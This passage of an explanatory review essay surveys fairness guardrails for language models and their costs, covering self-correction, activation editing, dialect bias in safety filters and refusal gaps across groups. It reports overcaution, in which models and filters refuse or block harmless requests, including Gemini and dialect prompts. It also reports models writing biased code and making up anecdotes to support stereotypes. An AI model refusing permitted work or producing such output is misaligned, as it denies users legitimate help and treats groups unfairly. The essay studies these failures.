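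He measures compute in generator passes, each of which is one run of the writing model. Every word takes one pass to write and one for the gate. If the gate fires on a share φ of words and each of those needs Δ extra passes, the expected number of passes per word is 2 + φΔ. If Δ is 2, GPT-4o-mini's gate, which fired on 13% of words, gives 2 + 0.13 × 2 = 2.26 passes. Gemma 3's gate fired on about 95%, which gives 3.90. Making two extra passes for every word without a gate would take 3 passes per word, so in this case the gate saves passes only if it fires on fewer than half of the words.

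On GPT-4o-mini, the gate increased the total number of generator passes and judge calls for critique and revision, the most effective method, from 2.23 to 2.72 per word. Judge calls fell from 1.15 to 0.51 per word, but generator passes rose from 1.08 to 2.21. Without the gate, the method needed few generator passes because the judge did the checking and few words needed revising. For self-audit, the gate reduced the total from 4.05 to 3.04.

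### Noticing a bias without correcting it

Self-audit depends on a model's ability to repair its own mistakes. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by forcing models to begin their reasoning with a biased step, such as the claim that a CEO has to be dominant and so the male candidate fits better. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the models then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But". The team took these words as a sign that the models had detected the problem, though they are a crude indicator. The models usually still reached a biased conclusion.

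The team also asked four models to review and correct their finished answers. The models' average scores over six fairness tests and two reasoning tests fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. On one of the fairness tests, Qwen3-8B fell from 72 to 21. Some individual scores rose. For example, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 34 to 58 on another fairness test.

These results are much worse than Raheem's for self-audit. One likely reason is that Feng and colleagues mostly used tests with known correct answers, so a model could not raise its score just by sounding fairer. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since replacing one word is easier than repairing a chain of reasoning.

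Feng and colleagues' own remedy for bias is fine-tuning, which is not a guardrail, but they also tried adding other methods to the fine-tuned model. Self-correction raised its average score by 0.4 points, while BiasFilter lowered it from 81.7 to 78.6. They wrongly describe BiasFilter as keyword filtering, so it is unclear how closely they followed the original method.

### Repairing biased code

Bias in code can be easier to find, because the unfair rule may be written in the program. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, 2026) asked nine models to write programs that score job applicants, college applicants or patients. Some programs added points for being male. A checker that reads the program can find such a rule without waiting for hundreds of decisions, but it would miss a rule that worked through a proxy.

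Having the models reason before writing the code cut the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%. The effect varied widely between models. The share fell from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 60% to 64% for Qwen3-8B.

Sun and colleagues then built a system that checks the reasoning before the model writes any code. It appends a fixed sentence stating that the reasoning contains bias, and measures the probability the model assigns to that sentence. This probability should be higher after biased reasoning than after unbiased reasoning. If the system detects bias, it has the reasoning rewritten and generates the program from the new version. The detector reached an F1 score of 88, and the full system reduced bias in the code by 84% on average.

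A model can write biased code even when its reasoning shows no bias. In one case, a model reasoned that it should be careful not to disadvantage any group, then wrote code that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority. The detector also needs an adapter, a small set of additional parameters trained for each model, so a customer who can only send prompts to a closed model could not use it.

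### Correcting a series of outputs

All the methods described so far judge or change one answer at a time. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal logic for a whole series of outputs. This approach is closer to the distribution-based fairness that Dong and colleagues expected. The logic can express whether the series is balanced so far, how likely it is to stay balanced, and how many outputs someone would have to remove to restore balance.

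In the paper's example, a system draws six pictures of engineers, and the goal is three men and three women. If the first four show two men and two women, the last two can be man-man, man-woman, woman-man or woman-woman. The logic treats these four endings as equally likely, and two of them reach the goal, so it gives a probability of 1/2. If the system drew men 75% of the time, matching the share of men in the example's training data, the true probability would be 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%.

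Removing outputs can shrink a set considerably. If twelve pictures show nine men and three women, an even split requires discarding six pictures of men, which is half of the series. That may be acceptable for a gallery that nobody has seen yet. Removal would not help the CV screener, because an employer can't make its decisions fair by deleting some of the rejections. Someone also has to choose the target, which could be an even split or the actual share of women among engineers. Buda and colleagues demonstrate the logic only on this toy example.

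### Editing the model's activations

The strongest results on hiring come from a more invasive method. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White people and texts about Black people, and used the difference between the two averages to find a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

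While the model reads a CV, the software changes each activation v to v − (v·u − b)u. Here u is the direction, with length 1, v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 2 along the direction and the other averages 4, the edit sets every activation's position to 3. The model then has much less information about the candidate's race when it decides. The software does this for both directions, at every token and in every layer.

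This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in the realistic tests where the instructions had failed. It also worked on the CVs that signalled race only through a college, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) to 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

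The edit does not change the model's parameters, but it works inside the model, so it is not an outside guardrail. Only whoever runs the model could apply it, and Karvonen and Marks did not test it on the three commercial models. They also compared only Black and White candidates, and men and women. To reduce bias about age or disability, a developer would have to find additional directions and test the edit again.

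## What unfairness and other costs can guardrails create?

Software that looks for bias can itself treat groups unequally. The detectors that Majumdar and colleagues tested missed more bias against some groups than against others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) looked for a similar pattern in refusals. They wrote 800 templates asking for abusive text, such as a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve good schools or healthcare. They put each of 41 groups into every template and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

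A model should refuse all of these prompts. If it refuses less often for some groups, those groups are worse off, because anyone who wants to smear them gets more help.

On average, the models refused most often when the targets were Mexicans, transgender men, transgender women and Jews, and least often when they were Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists. Muslims also ranked near the top for refusals in every model, while Christians and atheists ranked near the bottom. All the models complied most often when the targets were heterosexual people.

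Differences between groups were statistically significant for every combination of model and characteristic except GPT-4o and gender (five groups, p = 0.087). Khorramrouz and Levy ran each prompt only once. The refusal rates are the most reliable part of the study, because the automatic sorting of answers was much better at recognising refusals than at telling full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer.

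Most of these refusals come from the models' training rather than from separate software, though Khorramrouz and Levy call both guardrails. The only outside filter they could switch on and off was Gemini's. Setting it to block content with a high probability of being unsafe did not significantly change the mix of answers, but that was the most permissive setting short of turning the filter off, and a stricter one might have done more. The study is therefore better evidence about how developers trained these models than about the filters around them.

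### Blocking by dialect

A filter can also fail people by blocking harmless requests. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, audited safety filters that check written requests to image generators before any image is made. They took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five other varieties of English.

The table shows results for two of the filters. NSFW-T is an open-source classifier from 2022, and the other is OpenAI's moderation service.

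| | Harmless prompts NSFW-T wrongly flagged | Harmful prompts OpenAI's filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than standard English. It wrongly flagged Indian English almost as often as standard English, and Jamaican English less often. OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects than in standard English.

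To test whether filters handle any unfamiliar text badly, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model rated them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point. One request for a picture of a boy in midair on a skateboard scored 0.05 for toxicity in its original form, 0.04 with typos, and 0.92 in African American English. The filter's blocking threshold was 0.5.

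The dialect version of that prompt has the boy doing "a sick jump trick", so the filter may have reacted to a slang word as much as to grammar. Translating the prompts back into standard English changed their measured meaning and toxicity very little, but no native speakers checked the prompts. The results show how filters respond to a language model's version of each dialect, which may have more dialect features than what people type.

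Another safeguard, PromptGuard, adds a safety signal to the request inside the image generator. By a rough automatic measure, it made about 20% of harmless images match the request noticeably less well when the prompt was in standard English, and 40% to 50% when it was in one of the dialects, even Indian English.

Adding a small amount of dialect text to the training data may fix part of the problem. Kim and colleagues retrained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, its false positive rates on the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. This was an easy test, though. The harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, so the classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly.

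Models trained to refuse some requests can refuse less often when the user writes in African American English. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías asked two open-weight models to respond to 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English with no stated identity, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. They used only one instruction sentence for each dialect, and the African American English one began with "Yo", so the models may have been responding to its casual tone.

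### Weaker protection outside English

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept spoken input, using a collection of requests called RedVox. Volunteers recorded harmful or stereotyped statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and added a short written question to each. For example, one volunteer said aloud that women are less logical than men, then asked in writing whether this might be true. Other requests paired a fully written prompt with silence or background noise.

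The models gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Most of the gap came from open models. Voxtral, the worst, reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its English rate. The English set contained more prompts than the others, so differences between the prompts could explain part of the gap, but the gap appeared in nearly every combination of model and language.

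These figures describe the models' own answers, without a separate filter. Filters have language gaps too, so adding one may not make up for a weaker model. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter caught 32% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24% in Bavarian. All five RedVox languages have plenty of training data, so protection may well be worse in languages that have less. Developers seldom check this. Of the 38 speech models that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, only three came with any published safety evaluation beyond English.

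### Measuring bias needs personal data

Dong and colleagues warn that fairness can conflict with privacy, citing Xiang's (2022) article on computer vision, *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*. Xiang points out that making a face-recognition system less biased can involve collecting a large, diverse dataset about people, which privacy rules may restrict.

The CV screener recommends 60% of one group and 48% of another, and to measure that gap, the employer also needs data on which group each applicant belongs to. The employer could ask applicants, though some won't want to answer, or guess from their names.

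Guessing which group applicants belong to makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. Suppose the two groups are equally large, their real recommendation rates are 60% and 48%, and the employer mislabels 15% of each. The recommendation rate for people labelled as the first group is then 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 48% = 58.2%, and the rate for people labelled as the second group is 49.8%. The measured gap is 8.4 points instead of 12, and the number of applicants needed per group for the gap to reach two standard errors roughly doubles, from 136 to 280.

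Hiding names from the screener also removes the clue that an auditor might use to guess applicants' groups. An employer could keep names and group data in a separate file that the screener never reads, but it would still have to collect and protect that information.

### Robustness and fairness

A robust system gives the same result when someone makes small changes to an input to fool it. Dong and colleagues write that robustness and fairness can also conflict. The work they cite concerns image classifiers that rely on a picture's background, and has little to do with social bias. They give a more useful example elsewhere: "randomized smoothing causes a fairness problem".

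Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If a large enough majority agree, one can prove that no change to the input below a certain size could alter the result. When the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies agree, that size is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 90% of copies agree, it is about 1.28σ. More noise therefore allows a stronger guarantee.

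Randomized smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate, and some classes lose much more accuracy than others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, tested this on small photographs. With the noise level σ at 0.12, the classifier was right on 67% of cats and 92% of cars. With σ at 1.00, it was right on only 22% of cats and 68% of ships, its best class. The gap between the worst and best class grew from 25 points to 46. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the classes. If the images that count as "cat" occupy a small region surrounded by other classes, noise pushes many copies of a cat image over the border, where they count as votes for another class.

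Cats and ships are not social groups, so applying this finding to guardrails is an analogy. One defence in the survey, SmoothLLM, does apply the idea to text by randomly altering several copies of a prompt and combining the results. If a filter already rates harmless prompts in some dialect as nearly harmful, random alterations could cause it to flag more of them. This is plausible but would need its own test, especially since ordinary typos had almost no such effect on NSFW-T.

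### How cautious should a guardrail be?

Dong and colleagues discuss the conflict between caution and usefulness at greater length than any other. They cite measurements by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that further training had probably changed the model's behavior without reducing its capabilities. Length is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a good refusal of an abusive request is short. But Dong and colleagues are right that a refusal can be the easy choice for a developer even when it is wrong for the user. They give the example of crime prevention, where a filter triggered by words such as "guns" would block much of the work.

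They also object that the common method of blocking any text whose predicted toxicity exceeds a fixed number lacks "valid justification and assurance". In the dialect audit, for example, the NSFW-T filter blocks at 0.5 and the LatentGuard filter blocks at a similarity score of 9.0131. Neither number indicates how many harmless requests an operator should be willing to lose. A single threshold can also affect people very differently, as NSFW-T's does with users of Chicano and standard English.

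Dong and colleagues propose measuring each requirement separately and then looking for the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other option is better on one measure without being worse on another. The three guardrail settings below are invented.

| Setting | Biased answers missed | Unbiased answers blocked | Extra blocking for dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 3 points |
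| Strict | 20% | 6% | 8 points |
| Retrained | 25% | 9% | 1 point |

On the first two measures alone, the retrained setting is off the front because the strict one misses less bias and blocks fewer unbiased answers, so a developer who looked only at those columns would discard it. With the third column included, all three settings are on the front, because the retrained one is best on that measure. Adding the running cost as a fourth column could not remove any of them, because it would not change how the settings compare on the first three.

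The method can rule out bad settings but can't determine which of the rest to use. A company that screens job applicants may accept extra false alarms to miss less bias, while the maker of a tool for novelists may prefer the lenient setting. The figures are also estimates. If the 1-point gap came from 50 dialect prompts, the true gap could easily be several points larger. For this reason, Dong and colleagues want statistical guarantees for the individual measures alongside the front. They would have experts from several disciplines set the requirements for a specific use, and they accept that some conflicts may have no full solution.

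### When should groups get different answers?

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle what a guardrail should count as bias. In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to draw people, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and gave two causes, which Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

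If a system always drew white men when asked for "a doctor", it would repeat a stereotype, so showing a range of people makes sense. The same adjustment produces a false picture when the request is for a particular historical group. Google attributed this mistake to how it tuned the system, but an outside guardrail that rewrote every prompt to ask for diversity could also make it.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used the episode as an example, criticizing a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort accuracy. Supporters of diversity measures would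 answer that a model's defaults are not neutral either, because they reflect whatever was common in the training text. Both sides can agree that the Viking pictures were wrong, but they are less likely to agree about the example of the doctor.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that treating groups identically is sometimes a mistake. One of their examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. A model that gives the same answer about the draft for both groups is wrong about one of them, but it would pass a test based on counterfactual pairs.

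Wang and colleagues' second example concerns values. They suggest that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist, because the first insult draws on an existing stereotype. They separate value-based questions like this one from fact-based questions, such as the one about the draft, and separate both from tests that only measure associations between words. They wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested ten models on them. Recognising relevant differences was a separate skill from avoiding bias in the usual sense, and existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognising those differences. For example, an instruction to ignore gender might help in a hiring decision but lead to a wrong answer about the draft.

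There is still a good case for identical treatment as the default. It is easy to state and test, and nobody has to rank groups by how much protection they deserve. It also guards against stereotyping, because a model allowed to use "relevant" differences will sometimes mistake a stereotype for one. Khorramrouz and Levy favor identical treatment for abusive requests, and want guardrails to judge what a request asks for and why, without relying on which group it names.

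Fact-based cases are easier to reconcile with this default, because a developer can check an answer about the military draft against the law and make an exception. There is no comparable way to check how harmful an insult is, and people who share the aim of fairness may still disagree about it.

The disagreement has little practical effect on the requests in Khorramrouz and Levy's study. A model can refuse to write a smear against either Jews or Taoists with almost no harm to honest users, even though someone might argue that the smear against Jews does more damage. It is harder to decide how to handle milder requests. Savoldi and colleagues found that some models, when prompted with the claim that men can't do the dishes, made up anecdotes to support it. A guardrail that treats groups identically would have to block those anecdotes or allow the same kind of joke about women. If a guardrail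 allows the jokes about men but blocks those about women, its developer needs a reason for the difference and must be prepared to defend it to users who disagree.
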